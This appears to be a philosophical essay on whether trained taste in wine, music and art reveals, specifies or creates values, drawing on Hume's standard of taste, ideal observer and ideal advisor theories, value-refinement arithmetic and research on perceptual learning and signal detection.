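# What Trained Taste Shows About the Values of Idealized Agents

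## The question: can better judges come to have new values?

Trained taste is the ability, gained through practice, to notice and judge differences in things like wine, music and craftwork. Suppose a novice and a trained taster drink the same two red wines. The novice finds both pleasant and says they taste alike. The taster notices that one is sharper and smells faintly of leather, prefers that one, and would drive some distance for another bottle. Ten years earlier, the taster would have given the novice's answer.

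Philosophers have used such people as models of a well-placed judge since David Hume wrote about the practised critic in the eighteenth century. Some later theorists go further and define value by the responses of a better-placed judge, so that a thing is good if someone with more information, more experience or fewer errors would value it. It then matters a good deal how the improvement affects a person. Training might only show people where to find what they already cared about, or it might leave them caring about something that nothing in their earlier outlook favoured. In the second case, the judge's verdict would owe as much to the training as to the person who began it.

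### Telling things apart and caring about the difference

The taster can tell the two wines apart. Psychologists call this ability discrimination, and it involves no preference for either wine. The taster also values one of them. This means finding it pleasant, which is all that liking requires, and also treating it as worth pursuing, protecting or caring about, as the long drive suggests the taster does.

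People can get better at telling things apart without changing what they value. UC Davis' *Study compares wine preferences, perceptions* (2014) describes how wine experts, consumers and a trained panel evaluated 27 wines from a California State Fair competition. The panel's job was to describe each wine's sensory characteristics, and a panelist can do that very well and still prefer beer. Hildegarde Heymann, the sensory scientist who reported on the evaluation, commented in Wines Vines Analytics' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?* that the panel's terms help explain what experts look for when they judge quality, but not what consumers look for. People can therefore drink wines with the same describable features but rank them by different features.

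What a person values can also change while their ability to discriminate stays the same. A woman who inherits her grandmother's piano may come to treasure the slightly tinny sound that she has noticed since childhood and used to find comic, even though she hears nothing new in it.

In the wine trade the two changes seem to happen together, which makes trained tasters an interesting case. The experts in Heymann's study agreed more about which wines they liked than the consumers did. Training may have made their likings more alike. But the study compared different people at one time, and people whose palates already suited the trade may have been more likely to enter it.

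The opening scene may also overstate the taster's advantage over the novice. World of Fine Wine describes work by Dominique Valentin and colleagues in Dijon, who repeatedly found that novices can do as well as experts on perceptual discrimination tasks without knowing it. A novice's remark that two wines taste alike is therefore weak evidence that they do taste alike to her. She may perceive a difference but be unable to put it into words or use it when she chooses a bottle.

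### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

An idealized agent is a hypothetical improved version of a person or judge, and idealization is the change that turns the actual agent into the improved one. Idealized agents help address a failure of a simpler theory, on which whatever a person wants is good for that person. In an essay on the forum LessWrong that compares theories using idealized agents with a proposal for setting the goals of AI systems, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass that they think holds water but that actually holds bleach. An obvious repair is to ask what the person would want if fully informed.

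The repair creates a new problem, because the fully informed person and the actual person have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The counterpart's wants for herself are therefore a poor guide to what the actual person should do. Several philosophers ask instead what the counterpart would want the actual person to want. Peter Railton's 1986 formula, for example, defines a person's good as what he "would want himself to want" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. John Harsanyi's 1982 formula refers only to the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind, so on a literal reading it does not solve the filmgoer's problem.

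The figure Railton describes is an ideal advisor. In an ideal observer theory, by contrast, the improved judge's own reactions count. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence of such a theory of morality in 1952, and commentators have read both Hume and Adam Smith as holding one. Jason Kawall stresses that in these theories acts are right because the observer would favour them, so the observer doesn't merely detect a rightness that was already there. He notes that philosophers have often given similar accounts of aesthetic properties.

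An ideal observer and an ideal advisor can reach opposite verdicts about wine even if they have the same taste. If the ideal observer enjoys the sharp, leathery wine more, then that is the better wine. An ideal advisor who also enjoys it more might tell the novice to buy the soft one, because the novice would find the sharp one harsh and would learn nothing from one glass.

Connie Rosati, whose 1995 paper gave ideal advisor theories their name, argued that information alone may not be enough to turn a person into her own ideal advisor, as a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the capacity to feel for them, but her advisor must feel for them to grasp how much her criticism hurts them. Idealization then gives her a new way of responding as well as more facts, and it begins to resemble training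 a palate. Rosati doubted that the actual person has to care about what such an advisor cares about.

crazy88 and the co-author separate two ways of specifying the improved agent. A theorist may list the traits that it has, such as unlimited knowledge, or may describe a process and take whoever comes out at the end. Actual tasters resemble the second sort of agent. They arrive where they are through particular bottles, teachers and companions, they need not be perfect in any respect, and other teachers might have turned the same novice into someone else.

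Some theories of value appeal to an idealized agent partly because doing so leaves room for error without making value entirely independent of human attitudes. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) counts something as a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. Value then depends on human psychology, but people can still be wrong about it because their present conditions may be far from ideal.

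The rest of the answer concerns motivation. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith sets out a puzzle about moral judgements. They seem to express beliefs, which can be true or false, but they also seem to bring some motivation with them, and motivation requires desire, which is distinct from belief. Smith's solution is that someone who judges an act right believes that she would desire to do it if she deliberated well. If she believes this and has no desire at all to do it, she is falling short by a standard that she accepts. Smith applies the idea to rightness and Lewis applies it to value in general. Both versions are attractive because they allow what is good to differ from what a person now wants while still connecting it with something that could motivate her.

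Lewis lists questions that any such definition must answer, including what kind of attitude valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Each of these is hard to answer for wine. For example, a taster who has spent ten years in Burgundy may be in ideal conditions for judging red wine, or may only have acquired the local taste.

### Revealing, specifying and creating

Training reveals a value when it shows which things have a feature that the person already valued. For example, a buyer who wants handmade furniture learns to recognise a hand-cut joint, and she now passes over chairs that she would once have bought. Her values have not changed, but she has become better at choosing furniture that fits them. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a listener has always loved one violinist's "warm" playing, and learns after some lessons that the warmth comes from a slow vibrato.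 She now seeks out slow vibrato. Perhaps she valued it all along and had no name for it. Or perhaps she valued only the warmth, and has begun to value slow vibrato for itself as well as for its effect.

Specifying a value means settling details that earlier attitudes constrained but left open. For example, suppose a student pianist wants to play a nocturne expressively. Her wish rules out metronomic playing but leaves open how long she should linger on a given note, which her training then determines.

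London and Mohseni (2025) set out to model this sort of change mathematically in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, where an agent becomes more precise about commitments she already endorses. Their opening example is a borderline case between revealing a value and specifying one. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could divide it in different ways. The arborist mainly values the seeds and the baker the rind, so one division suits both. If the arborist wanted seeds from the start but had overlooked that a division could deliver them, reflection revealed where her value lay. But if she had simply wanted the orange and worked out what she wanted it for only in conversation, reflection specified her value.

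Training creates a value only if the person comes to value something that no earlier attitude supported, even in outline. Clear cases are a little strange. Suppose an employer drills a waiter for years to set out glasses in even numbers, and the waiter ends up caring about even numbers of glasses for their own sake, even at home and in other people's kitchens, although he never cared about tidiness, symmetry, or his employer's approval. We wouldn't call him a better judge of glasses, so a value created by training isn't necessarily an improvement.

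Most acquired tastes, meaning likings that a person gains through exposure, effort or both, are less clear cases. A student finds a bitter liqueur disgusting, drinks it every week at a friend's table, and grows to love it and hunt for old bottles. None of her earlier attitudes favoured bitterness, but she enjoyed novelty and liked to be at ease among her friends. A defender of continuity could say that these attitudes supported the new taste in a general way.

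Whether training can create a value depends largely on how specific an outline the earlier attitude must provide. If a general wish to enjoy whatever one comes to enjoy is enough, no training could ever create a value, because that wish would have supported any result. If the earlier attitude must pick out the new object exactly, nearly every change creates a value. A usable standard between these is that an earlier attitude supports a new value to the extent that it favoured that result over others that different training could have produced. The student's love of novelty favoured the liqueur over her usual lemonade, but it did not favour bitterness over smoke or salt, so her case remains borderline.

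### What an old value leaves open

A small calculation makes the idea of an open detail more exact. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment.

On a scale from 0 to 10, a novice values every "red wine" at 5. Training then splits this class into two equally common kinds, A and B. If the old value must equal the average of the new ones, the new values must add up to 10. Many pairs of values satisfy this. One taster may end up valuing A at 9 and B at 1, while another values A at 4 and B at 6. These tasters rank the two kinds in opposite orders, yet both are consistent with the novice's 5, because it fixes only the sum of the new values.

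In general, the old value of a class equals the sum of each new subclass's probability times its new value:

old value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that a member of the old class belongs to the first subclass, v₁ is the new value of that subclass, and so on. The rationale is that a novice who picks up an unlabelled bottle is in effect gambling on its kind, so the bottle is worth to her what the gamble is worth. With n subclasses, n − 1 of the new values remain free, though the old value still constrains them. If three bottles in four are of kind A, the value of A has to lie between about 3.3 and 6.7 for the sum to equal 5, while the value of B can lie anywhere on the scale.

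Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, give a similar example about the weather. Someone planning a party puts the chance of rain at 0.4, then splits "rain" into downpour and drizzle, which are equally likely, and assesses the value of each new outcome. An indoor party in the rain had been worth 0.67. The new estimates are 0.72 for a downpour and 0.62 for drizzle, which average 0.67, as the rule requires. An outdoor party in the rain had been worth 0, presumably because the host was picturing a downpour. The new estimates are 0 for a downpour and 0.10 for drizzle, which average 0.05, so the old value has to be revised. This small correction raises the expected value of the outdoor party from 0.60 to 0.62, above the indoor party's 0.61, so the host now chooses the outdoor party.

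London and Mohseni adopt a more forgiving version of the averaging rule, which they call the refinement reflection principle. Someone about to look at a class more closely does not know what values she will end up with. The principle requires her present value to equal the average she expects across all the results she considers possible. Suppose the novice thinks training is equally likely to take her to (8,6) or (4,2). Those results average 7 and 3, so her present value of 5 satisfies the principle, although it matches neither. The principle excludes drift that she can foresee. If she is certain that training will bring her average down to 3, she should not value red wine at 5 today.

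London and Mohseni prove from this principle that refining one's values can be expected to make one better off, provided that it requires no sacrifice and that the subclasses might turn out to differ in value. If the novice considers the four pairs (6,4), (4,6), (5,5) and (9,1) equally likely, she can expect her favourite kind to be worth 6.5, the average of 6, 6, 5 and 9, whereas an unlabelled bottle is worth 5. She gains because she can choose the kind she prefers. But she measures this gain by the values she will have after training, and she is justified in counting it as a gain now only because the reflection principle, which London and Mohseni assume, ties those values to her present ones. They set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences.

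Now let kind B be spoiled bottles. The novice cannot recognise them, but she has always wanted to avoid spoiled wine and would have put its value at 1 had anyone asked. Her attitude to spoilage supplies the missing equation. If B is worth 1, then A must be worth 9, and no number is left free. Training has revealed which bottles she already wanted to avoid. (With a more realistic share of spoiled bottles, say one in twenty, sound wine comes out at about 5.2.)

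By contrast, another taster might end with 4 for A and 2 for B, where both kinds are sound. Her average has fallen to 3, and the training has overturned the old value. She may have found out that she never enjoyed ordinary red wine as much as she supposed, or she may have enjoyed it until years of better bottles spoiled the pleasure. She has not come to value anything new in either case, so a change in the average is not enough to show that training created a value.

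An average that holds doesn't prove continuity either. A taster at (9,1) may love A for a leathery smell that nothing in her earlier attitudes favoured, while her new distaste for B happens to balance the sum. The equation restricts only the total, so it doesn't show where each number came from. London and Mohseni treat the unrefined agent's values as the coarse part of a complete valuation that an agent without limits would already have. Their equations would hold just as well if the finer values came into existence only during the training. To tell whether the training revealed the 9 or created it, we need evidence about what the taster cared about before she started and what the training did to her.

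## Hume's account of the trained critic

Hume answers both questions in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thinks people share a nature that disposes them to enjoy the same things, and that training removes what keeps them from doing so. According to Theodore Gracyk's *Hume's Aesthetics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume wrote the essay in some haste because he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul from a book, and his publisher needed more pages.

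### The problem

Hume begins with a conflict within common sense. One side is the proverb that it is fruitless to dispute about tastes, and he gives an argument for it. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the mind, so if a thousand people hold different opinions on one subject, only one can be true. A sentiment, meaning a feeling of approval or displeasure, refers to nothing beyond itself. If a thousand readers have different feelings about a poem, none of them is mistaken, because its beauty exists only in their minds.

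Yet some judgements of taste seem absurd. Hume thought it no less extravagant to rank the poet John Ogilby level with John Milton than to think a molehill as high as Tenerife. He thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison. Sverdlik (1986) remarks in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality* that this example has aged badly, since Bunyan's reputation later rose.

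Hume's solution is to look for regularities in people's feelings. He argues that certain qualities please us because of how the human mind is made, and that when they fail to please someone, the cause is a defect in that person or an unfavourable situation. For example, a man with a fever does not trust his palate, and we call the colours that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true ones, even if colour exists only in the senses. Hume's evidence for such regularities is the lasting popularity of some works. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, and still pleased them in Hume's Paris and London despite every change of religion, government and language. Commentators call this the test of time.

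### The five marks of a true judge

Hume thinks most people have some defect that distorts their judgement, and he describes the true judge by five qualities that correct the main defects. A critic without delicacy responds only to an object's obvious qualities and misses the finer touches. A critic without practice has confused feelings. When he first meets a kind of art, he can say at most, and with hesitation, that the whole is beautiful or ugly, but after some experience he has a distinct feeling about each part. Hume also recommends reading a single work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and a showy style may please at first but later grow dull.

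Comparison corrects misplaced admiration, since a person who has seen only crude paintings may admire them intensely for their bright colours, which are real but minor beauties. Freedom from prejudice lets a critic judge a work from the position of its intended audience. He has to forget that the author is his friend, for example, or imagine himself among the listeners an ancient orator was trying to persuade. Good sense lets him see how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose, which for Hume is to persuade in oratory, instruct in history and please in poetry.

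Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with all five marks. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, follows the philosopher Peter Jones in treating practice and comparison as procedures for improving taste, and the other three marks as traits of the critic. Good sense and fairness are useful in any inquiry, so delicacy is the only trait specific to taste. Hume explains delicacy with a story about wine.

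### What the key proves

In *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza boasts that good judgement in wine runs in his family. In Hume's version of the story, two of his kinsmen give their opinion of a large cask of wine that people expect to be excellent. One tastes it and says it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, but notices a taste of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

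The key shows that the kinsmen had not imagined the two flavours, but it does not show that the flavours made a good wine worse, as they had also claimed. Sverdlik points out that the people who laughed could admit that they had missed the leather and iron and still call them interesting, or even improvements. A taster who seeks out wines that smell faintly of leather might take the first kinsman's complaint as a reason to try the wine.

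Hume created this difficulty when he retold the story. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, observes that Cervantes's kinsmen only name the flavours. According to MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, one of them touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Cervantes wrote a tall tale about discriminating flavours, and finding a key is a good way to end it, but Hume wanted an example of disagreement about merit.

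The key in the cask is unusual even as evidence of what a wine tastes of. If the kinsmen had called the wine fruity, nobody would have found fruit at the bottom of the cask, but the wine could still have tasted fruity. Sverdlik similarly notes that a ham can taste smoky even if nobody has smoked it. If two listeners disagree about whether a sonata sounds bittersweet, they can do little except listen again more carefully.

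The kinsmen were also imperfect tasters. Hume says delicacy requires organs so fine that nothing escapes them, yet one man missed the iron and the other missed the leather. Shelley concludes that true judges are ideal and that no actual taster matches them. He recognises that this creates a dilemma for Hume. Actual critics make mistakes and disagree, so their verdicts cannot be an infallible standard, but ideal critics deliver no verdicts for anyone to consult.

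### Rules in place of the key

Hume says that producing a general rule of composition in the arts is like finding the key. People arrive at such rules by observing which qualities please or displease them when each occurs alone and in a high degree. Sverdlik sets out how a rule is meant to settle a dispute. For example, a critic says that a wine is flawed and a drinker disagrees. She reminds him of several strongly metallic wines that he disliked, and they agree that a metallic taste is a fault. She then gets him to notice a faint metallic taste in the disputed wine. He has to conclude that the wine is flawed and that he lacked the delicacy to detect it.

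This argument does connect the flavour with merit, because it starts from the drinker's own dislikes. It also makes training a clear case of revealing a value, since he already wanted to avoid metallic wine and now knows that this wine is metallic. But the argument assumes that a quality people dislike in large amounts will also displease them as a trace among other qualities. Salt is a counterexample, since a spoonful is disgusting but a pinch improves a soup.

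The drinker may also give up the rule and say that he now tastes the metal and, in this wine, likes it. Hume is in a weak position to object, because he lets feelings overrule rules. He thinks the poet Ariosto pleases readers in spite of his incoherent stories and his mixture of serious and comic styles. But if readers did enjoy those features, Hume writes, "they cannot be faults", and critics would have to change the rule.

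Windsor therefore treats a rule as evidence that can be overturned by further experience. One disciple in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* has a hand that is too large, which is probably a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but might not be in a cubist one. If a gallery visitor keeps pointing out such things, and her companion keeps agreeing that they are blemishes once he sees them, he has growing reason to trust her taste. This seems right, but her record shows only that they dislike the same things. A companion who liked the oversized hand would have less reason to defer to her.

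Immanuel Kant denied that any rule could oblige a person to find something beautiful. Sverdlik discusses a later version of this view by Arnold Isenberg, who considered a critic's praise for the wavelike contour of four figures in a painting by El Greco. Isenberg argued that the critic is directing people's attention to something in this painting, not claiming that wavelike contours are good in general. A follower of Hume will reply that someone can see the contour and still think the painting poor, and that without a rule he has been given no reason to change his mind. Sverdlik thinks the two sides are at an impasse. If Isenberg is right, a teacher can help a student see the contour, but cannot prove to her that her existing values commit her to admiring it.

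### Does practice reveal values or create them?

Hume's description of practice supports the view that practice reveals responses a person was already disposed to have. As a person gains experience, he says, a mist seems to lift from the object, and they feel the kind and degree of approval that each part is "naturally fitted to produce". He adds that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. These people seem to have been disposed to enjoy it before they noticed it.

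However, being ready to value something is different from valuing it. A man who has never heard a fugue does not value the way its voices interweave, even if human nature guarantees that he would love it after a year of lessons. If this readiness counts as one of his earlier attitudes, the lessons reveal a value. Otherwise, they may create one. One reason to count it is that, on Hume's view, sound training leads everyone towards the same judgements, so the readiness favours a particular result and supports the new value more than a general wish to enjoy things would. But the readiness is a fact about how he would react, and he may not currently care about anything that resembles a fugue. The drinker who already dislikes metallic wine is a much clearer case of someone whose training reveals a value.

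Near the start of the essay, Hume makes an observation that fits specifying better. He notes that everyone who speaks a language praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but that when critics discuss particular works, they find they meant different things by these words. A novice who wants to read elegant prose starts with a general value, and her training may settle which prose satisfies it.

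In another work, which Gracyk quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume calls taste a productive faculty that raises "a new creation" by colouring objects with our feelings. He is describing the origin of beauty in general, so the phrase gives no particular support to the view that training creates values. A novice's pleasure colours a ballad just as a critic's pleasure colours Virgil. Some commentators take Hume to hold that beauty is an object's disposition to please people under ideal conditions, much as a vase can be brittle even if it never breaks. Gracyk doubts this, partly because Hume denies that judgements of taste are true or false. Even on the dispositional reading, if a poem was beautiful before anyone studied it, that would not show that its future admirers already valued what makes it beautiful.

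Hume's remarks on comparison are harder to reconcile with the view that training reveals responses by removing obstacles to them. Popular ballads have some harmony, and a listener who knows nothing better enjoys it. Once he is familiar with finer poetry, the ballads give him pain and he calls them harsh. Nothing had prevented him from responding to the ballads before, so comparison has not removed an obstacle. It has given him a new displeasure, which is a reason not to train. Hume could say that the pain is a correct response to the ballads' low rank. Still, how low they seem to a listener depends partly on the best poetry he happens to have met.

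Custom raises a further doubt. Windsor points out that Hume, in his earlier *Treatise*, says things can be fitted to please us "by custom, or by caprice" as well as by our basic constitution. Hume also says, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody will convince a man unaccustomed to Italian music that a Scotch tune is not preferable. If the man spent ten years in Naples and came to love opera, he could not tell from the pleasure alone whether he had become free to respond as people naturally would or had picked up a local habit.

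Hume himself limits how much a shared nature can settle. Even people without any defect will disagree because of their personal temper, he says, or because of the manners of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, for a likeness to ourselves. Audiences also prefer to see customs like their own, and need some effort to enjoy a poem in which princesses fetch water. Such differences are blameless, and no standard can decide between the two sides. (He is stricter about old poems that describe vicious conduct without condemning it.)

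These concessions leave training and circumstance to determine much of a critic's taste. Hume thinks a critic errs if he approves of only one style of writing and condemns the rest, so a good critic will see merit in both Ovid and Tacitus, but human nature does not determine which of them he will love. Tastes also change with age, so a person who trains from twenty to fifty cannot attribute every change in taste to the training.

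Shelley thinks blameless variation explains why Hume asks for a joint verdict. If one true judge admires a poem that you dislike, perhaps you only differ in temper. That explanation becomes less plausible as more judges take the same side. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same teachers, who may have passed on a shared preference. The same doubt applies to the wine experts in California who agreed with one another more than consumers did. Hume's confidence that Addison was far better than Bunyan may also have been just the taste of his circle. The test of time offers some protection, since admirers in distant ages and countries are less likely to have had the same teachers.

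### The charge of circularity

The test of time also matters to the best-known objection to the essay, which Peter Kivy stated in a 1967 paper that Babich (2019) reprints in *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Good art is what good critics approve, and good critics are people with the five marks. If we can recognise the five marks only by seeing who approves of good art, the account is circular, and a clique could certify both its favourite books and its own good taste.

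Kivy thought the objection succeeded for only two of the marks, practice and comparison. Hume describes practice as the frequent contemplation of a kind of beauty, and comparison as weighing degrees of excellence, so we must already know what is beautiful to check whether a critic has done either. We can recognize the other marks outside the arts. People show good sense and fairness in other matters, and Kivy suggested that delicacy of taste tends to accompany delicacy of passion, a general emotional sensitivity. But he also argued that to say a critic has good sense is partly to praise her, so two people who disagree about a poem may also disagree about whether its admirer has good sense. They will then need a further standard to settle that.

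Windsor doubts that delicacy of passion can identify delicate taste. Hume recommended cultivating delicate taste to compensate for the sorrows that delicate passions bring, which suggests that people can have the passions without the taste. Windsor relies on the test of time instead. We can find out which works have pleased many ages and nations without knowing who the true judges are, then derive rules from those works and use the rules to identify people with delicacy. Practice and comparison require only enough works of enough different kinds. Some of the works should be bad, because a critic who knew only masterpieces could not tell how much blame a poor work deserves.

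This reply removes the circularity from Hume's definitions, but critics may still have influenced which works passed the test. Hume says that people of delicate taste spread their admiration to others, and Shelley takes him to mean that works win universal approval only after true judges have approved them. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and historians often credit his return in the twentieth to the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that the test requires only wide and lasting approval, whoever started it. This meets the charge of circularity but does not show that the approval comes from human nature, because critics who influence what people see and study may have trained the public whose approval seems to confirm their taste.

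Windsor is sceptical of Hume's appeals to universal feeling, including the claim that everyone will agree that the five marks make a better critic. He suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated, and notes that the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them first. He proposes that there are many worlds of art, each with shared feelings shaped by both nature and culture. If so, training would partly consist in acquiring the feelings of a particular world, as well as learning to perceive works more clearly.

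### Is delicacy a matter of perceiving or feeling?

Many commentators understand delicacy as fine perceptual discrimination. Gracyk (2011), in *Delicacy in Hume's Theory of Taste*, argues that Hume instead means delicacy of imagination, and Windsor agrees. A musician with a delicate ear hears an octave in a piece as well as the individual sounds that make it up. A reader needs imagination even more, since she perceives few of a poem's qualities with her senses.

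Hume also requires feeling. A person lacks delicacy if she is unmoved by a faint quality that pleases or displeases people when it is strong. A taster who correctly reports a trace of iron but does not mind it would fail this test. Windsor thinks the feeling needs no refinement of its own, because it is only as delicate as the perception behind it. In *Aesthetic Taste*, Martínez Marín and Schellekens quote a similar view from Ted Cohen, who says that a person with more delicate taste gets more pleasure as a direct result of identifying qualities that others miss.

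Martínez Marín and Schellekens hold that taste requires perceptual discernment and emotional sensibility, and that both need training. They discuss Bergotte, a dying novelist in Proust, who reads a critic's article and goes to look again at Vermeer's *View of Delft*. He notices a little patch of yellow wall for the first time, finds it precious, and decides he should have written his own books that way. They call this attunement, in which a person adjusts her emotional sensibility to the character she perceives in a work, and can then perceive more of it.

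If Cohen is right, a teacher who sharpens a student's perception only helps her notice more things that she was already disposed to like. If feeling needs its own training, the teacher may also be shaping what she likes, and two students who see the same yellow patch could learn to feel differently about it. Bergotte's experience is compatible with both views, since the painting was already one of his favourites and his delight in the patch may have grown out of that. A student who began by finding Vermeer dull would be a better test.

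## How training makes new distinctions perceptible

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in perception that comes from practice or experience. William James gave a classic example in 1890 of drinkers who could taste whether a glass of Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle.

Some other changes resemble perceptual learning but don't alter perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) describes a contrarian who stops liking his favourite beer when he learns that everyone else likes it, although it tastes the same to him as before. A concertgoer who reads in the programme that the next movement is a scherzo has gained only a belief, unless the music also sounds different to her.

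### Finding differences or adding them

In 1955 the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson argued that the senses already supply a rich signal. On their view, as Goldstone (1998) summarises it in *Perceptual Learning*, people like William James's drinkers improve by extracting information that they previously left unused. The rival view was that the signal is meagre and the learner enriches it with memories and associations.

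The Gibsons showed people a coiled scribble and asked them to pick out exact copies of it from a pack of similar ones. People improved with practice although nobody told them which choices were right. This is hard to explain on the enrichment view. An association can help someone tell two scribbles apart only if each scribble calls up a different association, and that can happen only if she already responds to the scribbles differently.

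Associations may still explain part of this learning. Goldstone notes that people usually learn to tell things apart faster when they attach different labels or responses to them, and that the psychologist Geoffrey Hall attributed many supposed cases of perceptual learning to associations growing stronger or weaker.

The Gibsons' view fits Hume's image of a mist lifting from the object, since the two halves of the bottle differed all along. But, as with the man who had never heard a fugue, the drinker need not have already valued that difference.

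### Four ways perception changes

Goldstone distinguishes four mechanisms of change inside the perceiver. One of these, differentiation, separates things that used to seem the same, as with the Madeira. The fourteenth-century philosopher Vedānta Deśika described jewellers who come to see several colours in a gemstone where they once saw only one. Differentiation can also separate the dimensions of a single thing. Most adults find it hard to attend to a colour's brightness while ignoring its saturation, but art students and vision scientists are better at isolating such dimensions.

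Unitization joins parts into a whole. A beginner at the piano reads three notes one by one, while a fluent player sees a chord. In one experiment, people searched for a figure made of three line segments and kept getting faster over 20 sessions, as if the figure had become a single item. Some features are hard to join. In another, people who searched for a particular combination of colour and shape still had to search through the distracting letters after 1,664 trials.

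Attentional weighting changes which features a person notices. *Wine expertise* (Spence and Wang, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers added sugar to simplified wines. The sugar influenced experts and trained panellists somewhat less than it influenced novices, which suggests that they were better at attending to each element of the flavour separately. People cannot always switch off trained attention. If they practise looking for certain letters, those letters keep drawing their attention even when the task is to ignore them. Similarly, one out-of-tune octave might stop a piano tuner from enjoying a concert.

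Through stimulus imprinting, a person develops a specialised detector for something she has met many times. People identify spoken words more accurately in familiar voices, for example, and an opera regular may recognise a soprano from a single phrase.

These mechanisms make the Gibsons' question harder to answer in one word, because training adds a new detector to the listener, but the soprano's voice had its character before anyone learned to recognise it.

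Learning can also distort perception. People often find it easier to tell apart two sounds from different categories than two equally different sounds from the same category. Expert musicians show this effect strongly for the intervals between notes and novices do not, so training probably sharpened the boundaries. In Goldstone's experiments, learning to sort things into categories made members of different categories seem less alike. Learning may also make people less sensitive to some differences. Two-month-old infants respond to differences between speech sounds that they ignore by ten months if their native language treats the sounds as the same.

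A musician who grew up with a different scale would presumably have different boundaries. Two highly trained listeners could then each hear differences that the other misses. This is a problem for the idea that an idealized listener simply hears more than the rest of us, because the listener would need some particular training, and each kind of training makes some differences easier to hear and others harder.

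### Better discrimination or more willingness to say "different"

Suppose a teacher gives a student pairs of wines and asks whether the two glasses are the same or different. After a month, the student catches more of the real differences. Her palate may have become sharper, or she may only be saying "different" more often because she has learned that serious tasters are expected to notice differences. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a framework for separating the first explanation, which it calls discriminability, from the second, which it calls response bias.

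The teacher needs to include some identical pairs. The hit rate is the share of truly different pairs that the student calls different, and the false-alarm rate is the share of identical pairs that she calls different. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula is based on the idea that a taster's impressions are noisy. Two glasses from one bottle will sometimes seem different to her, but the impression of difference is stronger on average when the wines really are different. She answers "different" whenever that impression passes some threshold. d′ measures the distance between the two averages, which stays the same if she lowers the threshold, even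 though both rates rise.

Here are three invented tasters:

| Taster | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 − (−0.25) | about 0.5 |
| Bolder novice | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.84 − 0.31 | about 0.5 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 − (−1.28) | about 2.6 |

The bolder novice catches 20 more real differences in every hundred than the first novice does, and she would sound more like an expert at a tasting. But she also reports a difference in 62 of every hundred identical pairs, and her sensitivity is no better. A teacher who used only different pairs would have congratulated her. (For same-or-different judgements the formula gives a rough index, since an exact figure depends on how the taster compares the two glasses.)

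Trained tasters can do better than a novice who is merely bolder about reporting differences. Owen (1979), in *Bias-free improvement in wine discrimination*, alternated three test sessions with two training sessions and found an improvement in same-or-different judgements that bias did not explain. Royet, Plailly and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of expertise in olfaction*, describe a study in which eight professional perfumers and flavourists and a trained panel of ten women tried to identify the components of mixed odours. With two or three components, the professionals had both more hits and fewer false alarms than the panel, which a change of threshold alone could not produce. But like other people, they could pick out at most three or four components.

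An unchanged d′ also does not prove that perception has stayed the same. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion when only the measured bias has moved. Suppose red lighting made every wine taste fruitier. Tasters would call both fruity and plain wines "fruity" more often, so their bias would shift but their d′ would not, even though all the wines would taste different to them.

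### What training improves

In 2002, Wendy Parr and colleagues compared eleven wine experts with eleven novices. Both groups needed about the same concentration of butanol, an alcohol with no special connection to wine, to notice its smell. But the experts were better at recognising wine-related odours they had smelled earlier in the session. Spence and Wang report that this advantage seemed to come more from memory for the smells themselves than from memory for their names.

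Butanol may not be a fair test of a wine taster's sense of smell. Sophie Tempere and colleagues tested between 100 and 150 experts on ten compounds that matter in wine and found that the experts had lower thresholds for only two. One was diacetyl, which smells of butter and comes from a fermentation used for some white wines. The other was a mixture of ethylphenols, which the spoilage yeast *Brettanomyces* produces. Wine courses teach students to look for buttery smells, so training plausibly helped. The experts had no advantage with cork taint, another well-known fault, and Spence and Wang suggest that sensitivity to it may depend more on genes.

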